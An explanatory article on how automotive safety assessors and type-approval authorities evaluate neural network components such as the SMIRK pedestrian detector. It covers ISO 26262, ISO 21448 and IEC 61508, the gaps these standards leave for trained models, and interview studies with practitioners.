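# Automotive safety assessors and neural network evidence

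## What an automotive safety assessor checks

An automotive safety assessor is a person or body, independent of a car's developers, that judges whether the developers have shown its safety-related systems to be acceptably safe. Most of these systems are electronic, including brakes, steering, airbags, cruise control and a growing number of functions that act for the driver. Assessors work from the developers' evidence, such as written requirements, design documents, review records and test results. The profession built its methods around software that people specify and write line by line. Many newer cars also rely on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Developers cannot supply all of the same evidence for a neural network, so assessors have had to work out what else they could accept.

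### Who assesses, and what they can refuse

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of car electronics, lets a company use its own staff as assessors if they are independent enough of the project. Nobody may tell the assessor what verdict to reach. According to *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018*, a guide by Kugler Maag Cie, a firm that sells assessments, an assessor who is not convinced writes a rejection, and the developers must then amend the product and repeat the assessment.

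Companies can also hire an outside assessor from a certification company, such as one of the TÜV firms, SGS, DEKRA, exida or UL. *Automotive functional safety assessment (ISO 26262)*, a service description from the certification company DNV, includes process evaluation, gap analysis and independent confirmation measures under "assessment". A certification company can refuse a certificate or a favourable report. The refusal has no legal force of its own, because ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard, but it can still harm a supplier. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, points out that most contracts with electronics suppliers explicitly require compliance, so a supplier that falls short is in breach. ZVEI also treats full compliance as the minimum for the "state of the art" in functional safety, and as not generally enough for product safety.

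Type approval is a public authority's legal decision that a vehicle type meets the rules and may go on sale. In the EU, it is based on *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). Technical services handle much of the testing. These are organisations that a member state designates to carry out or supervise tests and inspections, and they can include the approval authority itself. The authority collects the test reports and other documents into an information package, which it must keep for ten years after the approval ends.

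An approval authority can keep a car off the market. It must refuse to approve a vehicle type if it finds that the type presents a serious risk to safety, even if the type complies with every applicable requirement. The same duty applies under the version of the regulation kept in British law. The authority therefore has to exercise judgement as well as check compliance, which matters when the technology is newer than the rules, as with the Dutch authority's approval of Tesla's driving system.

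The United States requires no such approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which set pass-or-fail performance tests. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a study for the US road safety regulator, contrasts these standards with ISO 26262, which prescribes an engineering process but sets no performance target for the finished car.

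### A pedestrian detector and the network inside it

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that uses a neural network, shows what an assessor has to deal with. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built it and, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published its whole safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its makers stress that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. It assists a driver on rural roads. A radar tracks objects ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision. When that falls below four seconds, the network uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. If it detects one, and a further check does not reject the image as unlike the training data, the car brakes at full power.

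A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. The pixel values of the image go in at one end. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and puts the sums through a simple function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and the next layer does the same with what comes out. In SMIRK's detector, which belongs to a family named YOLO, the final numbers stand for boxes around possible objects, each with a class and a confidence score. The weights usually start out random, and so the first boxes are useless. Engineers then train the network. They feed in images in which the correct boxes are already known, measure the error *L* between those boxes and the network's, and calculate for each weight *w* whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. Each weight moves a small step the other way:

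*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is the step size. After a great many rounds the error on the training images is small, and the engineers freeze the weights. At no point does anyone write down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

### One assessment from start to finish

An ISO 26262 project begins with hazard analysis, in which the team asks what harm the system could do if it misbehaved, and in which driving situations. Borg and colleagues found that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian or brake for something that is not one, which they call ghost braking. They rated a miss as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

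Analysts use these judgements to assign a grade, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. They score severity from S0 to S3, exposure (how common the dangerous situation is) from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3, where C3 means that hardly anyone could avert the harm. If none of the scores is zero, adding the three digits gives the grade: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. To use invented scores, ghost braking at S3, E4 and C3 is ASIL D, while a missed pedestrian at S3, E3 and C1 is ASIL A. Ghost braking gets the stricter grade because a driver can still brake when the system misses a pedestrian. Without a driver, C1 becomes C3 and the same miss is ASIL C.

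Much therefore depends on scores that may have little data behind them. Van Eikema Hommes analysed adaptive cruise control on a tightly curved motorway exit, where the radar's limits may prevent the car from slowing safely and it may hit the vehicle in front. Severity is S3, but low exposure and a controllability of C0 or C1 bring the result below ASIL A. She could not see what evidence supported the controllability score. A company would have to test drivers with the finished interface to get such evidence, but that interface usually does not exist when analysts assign the grade. However, the standard requires the grade to follow the worst driving situation, so other situations might raise it.

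The grade then determines how much the developers must do. The table combines Kugler Maag Cie's account of the assessment duty with the hardware limits that the chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020) lists for each level.

| ASIL | Assessment before release for production | Limit on random hardware failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | None listed |
| B | Advisable; a company that skips it must justify this | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
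| C | Mandatory, by someone from a different team | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| D | Mandatory, by someone from another department or outside the company | 10⁻⁸ per hour |

The assessor next checks the safety requirements. SMIRK's top requirement is that the car shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into a requirement to identify pedestrians and a requirement to reject false alarms, with numerical targets for each. Within 80 metres, the network must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy and produce no more than 0.1% false positives per image. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. Requirements for ordinary braking code would not normally allow a 7% error rate.

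Engineers then divide the requirements among hardware and software parts, design and build each part, and test it against its requirements. The assessor should start before they finish. Kugler Maag Cie advises car makers to hold a first interim assessment after the hazard analysis and the safety plan, a second after the safety concept (to avoid having to change the whole approach later), and a third once the control units are in pre-series vehicles.

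For the final assessment, the developers assemble the safety case from all these documents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary part of the standard, separates an audit, which examines a process, from an assessment, which examines whether the product achieves the standard's objectives. An assessor must therefore understand the technical solution. The work involves interviews, reading and a lot of version checking, to confirm that the good test results belong to the software and calibration data that will go into production. The developers have to supply the safety arguments, and the assessor evaluates them. The verdict is acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Even an acceptance is a recommendation that states which checks the assessor made, and Kugler Maag Cie states explicitly that the report is not a safety certificate for the product.

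Kugler Maag Cie concedes that assessors are not product specialists and cannot check software as carefully as the developers' own reviewers and testers should. Van Eikema Hommes argues that a development team will naturally present the evidence in its own favour, while an independent reviewer may know too little about the design to find what the team overlooked. She suggests that good engineering practice at every stage may do more for safety than independent review at the end. The assessor's verdict therefore depends on careful people having already examined the product in detail and left a record.

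### Why hardware gets a number and software gets a method

The limits in the table apply only to random hardware faults, which come from wear and chance breakdown. A limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour allows ten failures in a billion hours, or about four a year across a fleet of a million cars each driven 400 hours a year. Since 2018 the measure has been the average probability of failure per hour over the system's operational lifetime, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018).

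Engineers can calculate such a figure before they build a single car. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* shows how with a warning function that fails if a resistor breaks open, or a capacitor shorts, or two lamps both burn out. Historical component data supply a failure rate λ for each part. Over a short period *T*, and if the parts fail independently, the probability that the function fails is roughly

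λ(resistor)·*T* + λ(capacitor)·*T* + λ(lamp 1)·*T* × λ(lamp 2)·*T*

The last term is tiny, which is why duplicating a part helps so much. The method works because manufacturers make these parts in huge numbers and have records of how often they fail.

Software does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, meaning that they come from a wrong specification, a poor design or a coding error, and are present in every copy. Texas Instruments gives the example of a car whose designer specified square wheels. Such a failure follows from its cause every time, so handbooks list no failure rate for it. Duplication does not help either, because two redundant elements with the same fault will fail in the same way, as Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* notes. ISO 26262 therefore leaves systematic failures out of the hardware calculation. The aviation software standard DO-178C likewise does not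 accept software reliability calculations as evidence.

ISO 26262 gives software developers methods to follow instead of a numerical target. They should keep the architecture modular and simple, follow coding rules such as MISRA C (which bars risky uses of the C language), trace each requirement through to the code, control changes, and review and test their work. This approach rests on the reasonable assumption that developers who work this way leave few dangerous faults, but it does not show how many remain. Van Eikema Hommes found little guidance in the standard on how to tell whether a design is simple or testable enough. She also cites research by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who attributes most software-related accidents to flawed or missing requirements. Good coding does not catch these problems, because the code still does what the requirements specify.

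### When nothing has broken

If SMIRK's network misses a pedestrian in fog while the camera, processor and code all work as designed, the miss is a performance insufficiency, a limit on what the component can do that causes harm although nothing has broken. The cruise control on the curved exit has the same problem with its radar. ISO 26262 concerns malfunctioning behaviour, and its scope statement, in BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety concept phase*, excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems.

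ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks. As Borg and colleagues describe the process, developers start from the specified function, ask how it could cause harm without any fault, and look for triggering conditions such as the fog. They then verify the system by testing it in known hazardous scenarios. In validation, they search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed and add any they find to the known ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function, perhaps by restricting the roads or weather in which it may operate, and repeat the process.

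The hard part is deciding when to stop. The team has to estimate how likely a car is to meet a hazardous scenario that the team has not found. ISO 21448 gives high-level guidance, and the developer must work out what evidence would be enough. (ISO has since added a document specifically on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.)

### Design-level assurance and statistical testing

Design-level assurance is confidence in a component that comes from how people specified, built, reviewed and analysed it. SMIRK's braking module, for example, is ordinary code, so a reviewer can read the condition that triggers the brakes, trace it to the requirement, and check that the tests exercised both outcomes. A reviewer who understands the condition can also predict what the module will do at a speed that nobody tested.

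In statistical testing, engineers run the component on many test cases, or drive it for many kilometres, count the failures, and estimate or bound the failure rate. They do not need to understand the mechanism, and they may find failures that nobody had imagined. But the estimate applies on the road only if the sample matches the operational profile, meaning how often each situation occurs in real use. For example, a detector that does well on a thousand sunny images might do badly in a country with long winters.

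Most tests in a conventional ISO 26262 project are design-level. Each one checks something that a person wrote down, and engineers track branch coverage, the percentage of the program's decision branches that the tests have run. A team can reach 100% branch coverage without knowing how many failures to expect per million hours. SMIRK's developers, by contrast, can support its 93% accuracy requirement by counting hits and misses on images that they kept out of training, even if nobody understands how the weights produced those results.

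## Why the usual software evidence does not fit a trained network

Part 6 of ISO 26262 sets the rules for software and follows the V model. Developers work down the left side of the V, where they write the safety requirements, turn them into an architecture, divide the architecture into small units and write the code. They then work up the right side, testing the units, the assembled parts and the complete software against the matching descriptions on the left. SMIRK's braking module could go through this process without special difficulty. The pedestrian detector is also software, so Part 6 calls for the same evidence: a complete specification, links from each requirement to the code, design review, static analysis, unit tests and a measure of how much of the code the tests have run.

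Two analyses from the University of Waterloo in Canada compare these demands with machine learning in detail. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) rates the standard's software techniques, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) goes through the software requirements one by one. Both use the 2011 edition, which was then current.

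### Nobody can fully specify "pedestrian"

The requirement for the braking module can be complete. "Brake if the time to collision is below four seconds and the detector reports a pedestrian" defines the correct output for every possible input, and a reviewer can check any case against it. The detector takes an image and outputs yes or no. To specify it completely, someone would have to write down a condition that holds for exactly the images that contain a pedestrian.

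Salay and Czarnecki show how far one can get. A sufficient condition is one that guarantees a yes:

*I* satisfies *C*(suf) ⇒ *F*(*I*) = yes

Their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up. It leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and anyone partly hidden behind a parked car. A necessary condition is one that every pedestrian meets:

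*F*(*I*) = yes ⇒ *I* satisfies *C*(nec)

One example of a condition for identifying a pedestrian is a height of less than eight feet, but dogs and litter bins also meet it. A complete specification needs a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Even the height limit is uncertain. The 2017 analysis put it at nine feet, and a tall parent with a child on their shoulders comes close to eight.

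A more careful list of body parts would not help, because the detector receives pixels, and "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian" is. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They also cite psychological evidence that rules capture such human categories only partly and that people need examples as well. If that is right, even a more diligent requirements team could not fully specify a pedestrian through rules.

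A specification covers every input, including images that nobody has taken, so developers cannot use their labelled training images as one, however many they have. Those images may include few of the rare scenes that matter most for safety. Checking that a network reproduces its training labels does not verify the network either, because it was fitted to those labels.

Developers can still write a partial specification. One useful kind is an invariant, a change *g* to the image that should leave the answer alone:

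*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*)

Here *g* might shift the scene one pixel to the right or add snow. Such a rule applies to an unlimited number of images, more than any data set can contain, and developers can use it to generate test images or check the finished network. The rule is weak on its own, because a detector that outputs "no" for every image satisfies every invariant of this kind.

Sometimes the team can avoid the problem by choosing a stricter requirement. For example, "Detect all obstacles within 10 metres" covers every pedestrian, and engineers can specify and meet it using radar or lidar (laser ranging) and ordinary code. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose a gate at the start of each project that requires the team to use ordinary code if it can acceptably meet the safety requirement. SMIRK would probably be allowed to use a neural network under this rule, because its radar already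 finds objects and its network stops the car from braking at full power for those that are not people.

### Tracing and reviewing a requirement that ends in weights

Traceability means that an assessor can follow links from each hazard to a requirement, then to the design, and then to the code. For the braking module, the last link leads to a few lines of code. Salay and colleagues point out that a team can still trace the detector's requirement to "identify pedestrians" up to the hazard of hitting one, and can trace data requirements down to the images it collected. But the team cannot trace requirements any further inside the network, because no weight or group of weights exists specifically to meet a requirement such as recognising pedestrians at 80 metres.

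A reviewer could still open the file of weights and read it, but this would tell them little, because the effect of one weight depends on others. For example, a neuron might multiply its input *x* by 3, replace a negative result with zero and pass the result to the next layer, which multiplies it by 2. For positive *x* the contribution is 2 × 3*x* = 6*x*. If the 3 is changed to 0.3 and the 2 to 20, the contribution is still 20 × 0.3*x* = 6*x*. A reviewer who sees the 0.3 cannot tell whether that connection is important without also seeing the 20. In a deep network they would need to see everything between the connection and the output, and detectors of SMIRK's type have millions of weights.

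Parts of an earlier assessment are also hard to reuse after a network is retrained. When programmers change one function, a reviewer can concentrate on that function and whatever depends on it. But Salay and colleagues note that a second training run can produce very different weights, even when the images are the same and the behaviour is similar.

Researchers have built tools that make networks easier to inspect, such as heat maps of the pixels that most influenced an answer. Salay and Czarnecki accept the output of these tools as possible evidence only if it describes what the network actually computed. Some tools instead learn to produce text that a person would find convincing, which is worthless to an assessor. An accurate heat map can help find bad reasoning, for example when a detector responds to the zebra crossing and ignores the person on it. But it explains only the answer to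 one image, whereas a reviewer who understands a line of braking code knows what it does for every input.

### Static analysis examines the wrong part

A static analyser checks a program without running it. In the braking module, it might find a variable that the program reads before setting, or a possible division by zero. An engineer should also run the analyser on the code that executes the network. However, that code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. Training does not change it, so the analyser would give the same report for a trained detector as for one with random weights.

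Some methods do analyse the weights. Salay and Czarnecki cite Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues (2017) that takes a network and a formally stated property and searches for either a proof of the property or an input that violates it. A typical property is that no small change to the pixel values of a given image can change the network's answer. A proof is design-level evidence, and stronger than most reviews of ordinary code can offer. However, it covers only the stated property, and for pedestrians only partial properties exist.

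### Unit tests that some images will fail

Testing carries over to neural networks better than review does. Salay and Czarnecki found that interface tests and tests of memory and processor use apply to a network directly. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately damage a component to see what happens, works if they alter weights at random. Tests derived from requirements work for whatever the partial specification covers.

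Part 6 requires unit tests to show that the software does what its specification states, and Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every test failure is serious, at every ASIL. This is reasonable for ordinary code, because a programmer who knows about a failing input can fix the fault behind it. But SMIRK's requirements allow for the network missing some pedestrians. Retraining on the missed images may fix some of these misses, but it also changes other weights and can make correct answers wrong. The standard makes an allowance for random hardware faults, but Part 6 has no similar allowance for these misses.

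A passed test can also mislead. If most of the pedestrian images in a collection are darker than the rest, a network can score well by responding to brightness. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to analyse why each test passed or failed, which again depends on the network being interpretable.

### Neuron coverage

Part 6 also calls for structural coverage, such as branch coverage. If no test of the braking module makes the car brake, branch coverage shows that one branch never ran, and the tester knows which test to add. The coverage figure is useless for the detector because almost any single image runs nearly all the code.

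Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a replacement in *DeepXplore*, a system for generating test images. They count a neuron as covered once some test image has pushed its output above a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the number of covered neurons divided by the total. Take a network of four neurons, a threshold of 0.5 and these invented outputs:

| Test image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
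| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian in sunshine | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Empty road | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The first image covers neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 50%. The second adds neuron 2 and raises coverage to 75%. The tester then searches for an image that activates neuron 4, hoping it will reveal behaviour that the first two images did not.

Covering neurons is only loosely analogous to covering branches. An untested branch contains instructions that a programmer wrote for some purpose but nobody has seen at work. A neuron matters for how it combines with the others, and has no purpose of its own that a test could confirm. Four neurons that are each on or off have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but three images can cover all four neurons while showing at most three of those combinations. The third image might complete the coverage even if it were random noise, from which the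 tester would learn nothing about roads.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took existing algorithms that alter an image until a network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons in image classification and driving networks. Test sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained less natural images and pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers, which suggests that coverage is a poor guide to test quality.

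Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated and enlarged an earlier experiment comparing two ways of generating test images, one that tries to raise coverage and one that follows the gradient of the network's error. They confirmed that the coverage-driven method was worse at finding defects. These experiments tested coverage as a target for generating images, so a team might still learn from a very low figure on an ordinary test set that its images are too alike. But a report of 95% neuron coverage gives an assessor little reason to conclude that the tests would have found the dangerous faults.

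### What the Waterloo analyses counted

Salay and colleagues found 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units. They classified each of the 34 as usable as it stands, usable after adaptation, or meaningless for a trained model. About 40% were meaningless, including the rule against using one variable name for several things, because a network has no variable names. Many of the techniques that the standard highly recommends did carry over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

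A year later Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods, apparently because they added eight topics for coding guidelines. They also asked how much of the standard's verification and testing would survive if developers lacked a specification, or if nobody could interpret the implementation. For each ASIL *a* they calculated a score:

*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) · *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*)

*R* is 2 for a highly recommended method *m* and 1 for a recommended one. *C* is 1 if the method still works and 0 if not. If three methods have weights 2, 2 and 1, and the only one that still works has weight 2, the score is 2/5, or 40%. The results below are averaged over the four ASILs.

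| Condition | Verification that remains | Testing that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

SMIRK's detector has neither a complete specification nor an implementation that people can interpret, and the analysis gives no score for this combination. Methods that need either one cannot be used, so at most 26% of the verification and 52% of the testing still applies to the detector. A partial specification would make some of the excluded methods usable.

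These figures depend on a few researchers' judgement of each method and give every highly recommended method equal weight. They measure how well a list of methods fits a technology, not how often a car with a neural network crashes.

Salay and Czarnecki's proposals are more useful to an assessor than the totals, because they attach a remedy to each gap.

| Part 6 requirement | Verdict for a trained component | Proposed change |
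| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete specification | Impossible for functions such as pedestrian detection | The strongest partial specification, plus requirements for the data |
| Coding guidelines | Mostly irrelevant | The most interpretable type of model that can do the job, with any exception justified in the safety case |
| Design principles for source code | Not applicable | None, because the field has no accepted equivalent |
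| Review and analysis of the unit | Applicable in principle, but highly dependent on interpretability | Verification against the partial specification |
| Unit testing | Mostly applicable | Analysis of why each test passed or failed |
| Structural coverage | Not directly applicable | Similar measures for networks, with any added tests held to the data requirements |

More broadly, Salay and colleagues recommended in their 2017 analysis that machine learning be kept inside individual components and that "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, be discouraged. Such a design has no separate detector or path planner for an assessor to examine. They also doubted that more or better training data alone could bring the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, and wanted the standard to require protection around the network.

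Both analyses are now dated. ISO published a second edition of ISO 26262 in December 2018, but its software part, Part 6, still assumes that people specify and write the code. The larger changes came in separate documents, first ISO 21448 and then ISO/PAS 8800. ISO published the latter in December 2024, and it includes requirements for the data behind AI components. A developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 no longer has to invent a substitute for each missing item in Part 6. The technical obstacles remain, because no standard can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

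### The Apollo assessment

The gap also appears when researchers assess a complete design. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) examines version 7.0 of Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, for use on 3.4 kilometres of the A270, a Dutch highway. The paper describes the operational design domain (the road, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work), presents a hazard analysis and risk assessment, sets safety goals, and derives requirements for the perception system. It then checks Apollo's design against those requirements.

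The team arrived at 58 safety requirements and found that Apollo's design met 38. The design met all the requirements for conventional software, so the developers had evidently not neglected engineering in general. But it failed most of the requirements specific to machine learning.

The assessment covered the design of one version on one short stretch of road. The code can still fail a requirement that the design meets, and an unmet requirement does not show that the software would miss a pedestrian. The result is still serious for an assessor, because the design did not adequately address 20 of the 58 requirements, and anyone could inspect the software.

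### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

ISO 26262 is the automotive version of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics in industry. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Its tables of software techniques have an entry for artificial intelligence. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because it may compromise properties such as correctness against the specification, predictable behaviour and a testable design. *AI at work* (2021) reports that the entry is neutral at SIL 1, though people often cite it as a ban.

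The entry covers AI used for fault correction, in which a control system responds to a fault in itself, rather than all neural networks. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes the accompanying description, in which AI supports tasks such as forecasting faults, correcting them and planning maintenance. The paper connects the negative recommendation with dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. SMIRK's weights are frozen and its network detects pedestrians, so on this reading the entry does not cover it. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if the assessor accepts the rationale.

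Even under the narrow reading of the table, SMIRK's network has trouble demonstrating the listed properties, whatever its task. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) adopts this reading and still concludes that the development of such components cannot directly meet the functional safety standards, because the components learn from a finite set of examples.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on the final proof closes on 13 November 2026, and the changes to the general part include a clarification about artificial intelligence (IEC, 2026). Earlier in the revision, however, KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, had reported no plans to cover AI in the new edition (*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*).

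The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sorts software technology into classes, an idea taken from ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Roughly, developers can build and review class I technology under the existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows methods that would be enough for class III. Under the draft, the general part of IEC 61508 applies to class I as it stands, and to class II together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A pedestrian detector could hardly be class I, because it lacks so much of the ordinary evidence.

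For such a detector, the new edition mainly refers to another document, which is unfinished. Comments on a draft of that document's third part, which contains the worked examples, closed only in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The old entry on AI may remain in the software part, since IEC's list of the main changes to that part does not mention it. None of this binds car makers directly, because cars have their own standard.

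### How far an alternative method can go

A developer can object that these comparisons take the tables too literally. ISO 26262 lets developers replace a recommended method with one that is not in the table if they explain why the substitute satisfies the same requirement. Similarly, a team whose tests cover too little of the code must either add tests or justify the shortfall. On this view, the 40% of unit-level techniques that do not apply to a network only require extra documentation.

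Ten of the 34 unit-level techniques are design principles for source code, such as limited use of pointers and no unconditional jumps, and they probably make up much of the 40%. A network contains neither pointers nor jumps, so they cannot be misused in it, and one sentence of rationale for omitting these principles should be enough. Salay and colleagues wanted the standard to state the intent behind each technique and accept any mature technique that serves it.

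Branch coverage is harder to replace because it shows whether the tests are complete and also helps to show that the unit has no unintended functions. A developer could partly demonstrate completeness by dividing the possible inputs by distance, lighting, posture and clothing, and showing that the test images include every combination that matters. Ruling out unintended functions is harder. Unintended code in the braking module is in a particular place, and coverage can expose it as a branch with no corresponding requirement. But if the detector has learned to ignore people who stand beside a certain kind of bus shelter, no branch contains that behaviour, so coverage cannot expose it.

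The rule helps least with the specification. Part 6 requires evidence that the unit complies with its specification, and no choice of method can show compliance with a specification that nobody can write. The developer then needs an exception to the requirement itself. ISO 26262 allows that too, but only with a rationale for why the non-compliance is acceptable. Someone has to assess that rationale, and Part 6 contains no measure of how good it must be. An assessor can judge a coverage shortfall in ordinary code by looking at the untested branches, but when the definition of "pedestrian" is missing, the assessor has to decide whether partial rules, a well-chosen set of images and a measured error rate are together enough.

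*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German ExamAI project, proposes dropping fixed tables of measures for machine learning and having developers argue, for each system, that the measures they chose are sufficient. That would be more honest than making a long series of exceptions to Part 6. But assessors would lose their checklist, and two competent assessors could more easily reach different verdicts on the same detector.

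## What studies of practitioners and regulators record

Comparing ISO 26262 with neural network technology reveals gaps in the standard, but it does not show what assessors think, or what they do when a developer brings them a neural network. Researchers have written a great deal about how certification might work. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) reviews 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020, on topics such as robustness, explainability and verification. Researchers have published far fewer interviews with the people who would have to supply or judge the evidence, and most of those interviewed are developers.

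### The Swedish workshops and two safety experts

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reported on six workshops with car industry experts in Sweden, part of a project whose partners included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. The participants tried to work out how ISO 26262 would apply to an example system, a camera-based animal detector. They could not settle whether a network was a software unit or a larger component, or how much test coverage would be enough. They also wondered whether they could treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure and apply the standard's numerical limits to it, which would give the network a permitted failure rate.

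Borg and colleagues concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of" deep neural networks (networks with many layers), and found that practitioners did not know how to approach certification agencies with one. The second finding is evidence that developers were uncertain, but it does not show that assessors refused such networks.

The same team ran an online survey in July and August 2017, and 49 practitioners answered. Twenty worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace, and the most common role was system architect. Twenty-nine said that their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features based on machine learning, and only ten thought their organisations well prepared. Respondents rated simulated test cases as the most promising remedy and probabilistic methods, which include confidence intervals, as the least promising. Statistical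 evidence therefore had little support among the kind of engineers who would produce it. But no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and the team recruited through its own network and LinkedIn groups, so the results may not hold for the whole industry.

Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, asked two functional safety experts how the standard could change. They started from the unit-level methods that ISO 26262 highly recommends for ASIL D, and concentrated on seven that Salay and colleagues thought needed adapting. The experts answered in writing, and the researchers then interviewed each of them for less than an hour. Both experts supported three adaptations:

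- Requirements should apply to the training process and the network's architecture, because nobody can usefully write them for individual connections.
- Developers should measure how sensitive the network is, since a slight change in the input should not cause a large jump in the output.
- Developers should design test cases more carefully, and include ways to detect when the network is uncertain or outside the conditions it was trained for.

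An assessor could examine all of this without reading the weights. But the advice comes from two people the researchers found through their own project, and the paper does not describe either as an assessor.

### Four doubts that need different answers

An assessor may distrust a trained network for any of four reasons. The network's answers may be unexplained, its training images may have come from the wrong roads, there may be no agreed limit on how many pedestrians the detector can miss, or the assessor may be new to neural networks and hesitate over evidence that a more experienced colleague would accept. A tool that explains the network's answers does not show whether the training images came from the right roads, and better images do not determine how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

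The fullest record of what approval staff think is a master's thesis on automated driving systems (ADS), *What are the barriers to responsibly certifying ADS on Dutch roads?* (Anand, 2024). Anand conducted 21 interviews in a project with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The participants included advisers on vehicle approval, a test inspector, an inspector for the car safety rating programme Euro NCAP, developers and academics. Anand grouped their complaints into 27 barriers, and five experts helped to rank these by severity and complexity in a group session. Nine ranked high on both. The thesis covers automated driving in general, so many of the complaints would apply even to a car without a neural network.

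| Doubt | Support from developers and academics | Support from assessors, including approval authorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can inspect the network | Yes, though some developers give it low priority | Not among the nine most serious barriers in the Dutch interviews |
| The requirements are vague | Yes | Yes, but about how the whole car should drive |
| The data are unproven | Yes | No direct support |
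| The assessor lacks training or precedent | Yes | Yes |

### Inspecting the network

In the 2017 survey, people who knew more about machine learning tended to rate its lack of transparency as a more important problem. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. This figure excludes 11 of the 49 respondents, who gave no rating. The correlation is some evidence against the idea that concern about transparency comes only from unfamiliarity with the technology.

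Later interviews suggest that developers can tolerate an opaque network for quite a long time. Between December 2021 and April 2022, a research team held seven group interviews with 19 people who worked on driving automation at five companies, recruiting through the Swedish car industry and its own contacts. Their first concern was typically getting the system to work rather than explainability, and they looked inside the network when it performed badly. Seven of the 19 brought up traceability. One explained that when a car misses a performance target, it is hard to find the module responsible, because a module that works on its own may still cause strange behaviour in combination with another.

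### Vague requirements

The Swedish workshops identified writing verifiable low-level requirements as one of the greatest challenges. Seventeen of the 19 people in the group interviews talked about breaking requirements down into smaller ones. One interviewee could estimate how accurate the perception system had to be, but could not say how precisely the annotators had to label the images without knowing how the software worked. Another wondered whether finding 99% of the objects would be enough. A third criticized ISO 26262 for expecting a product to be correct every time, which even conventional electronics do not achieve, and wanted the standard to allow statistical requirements.

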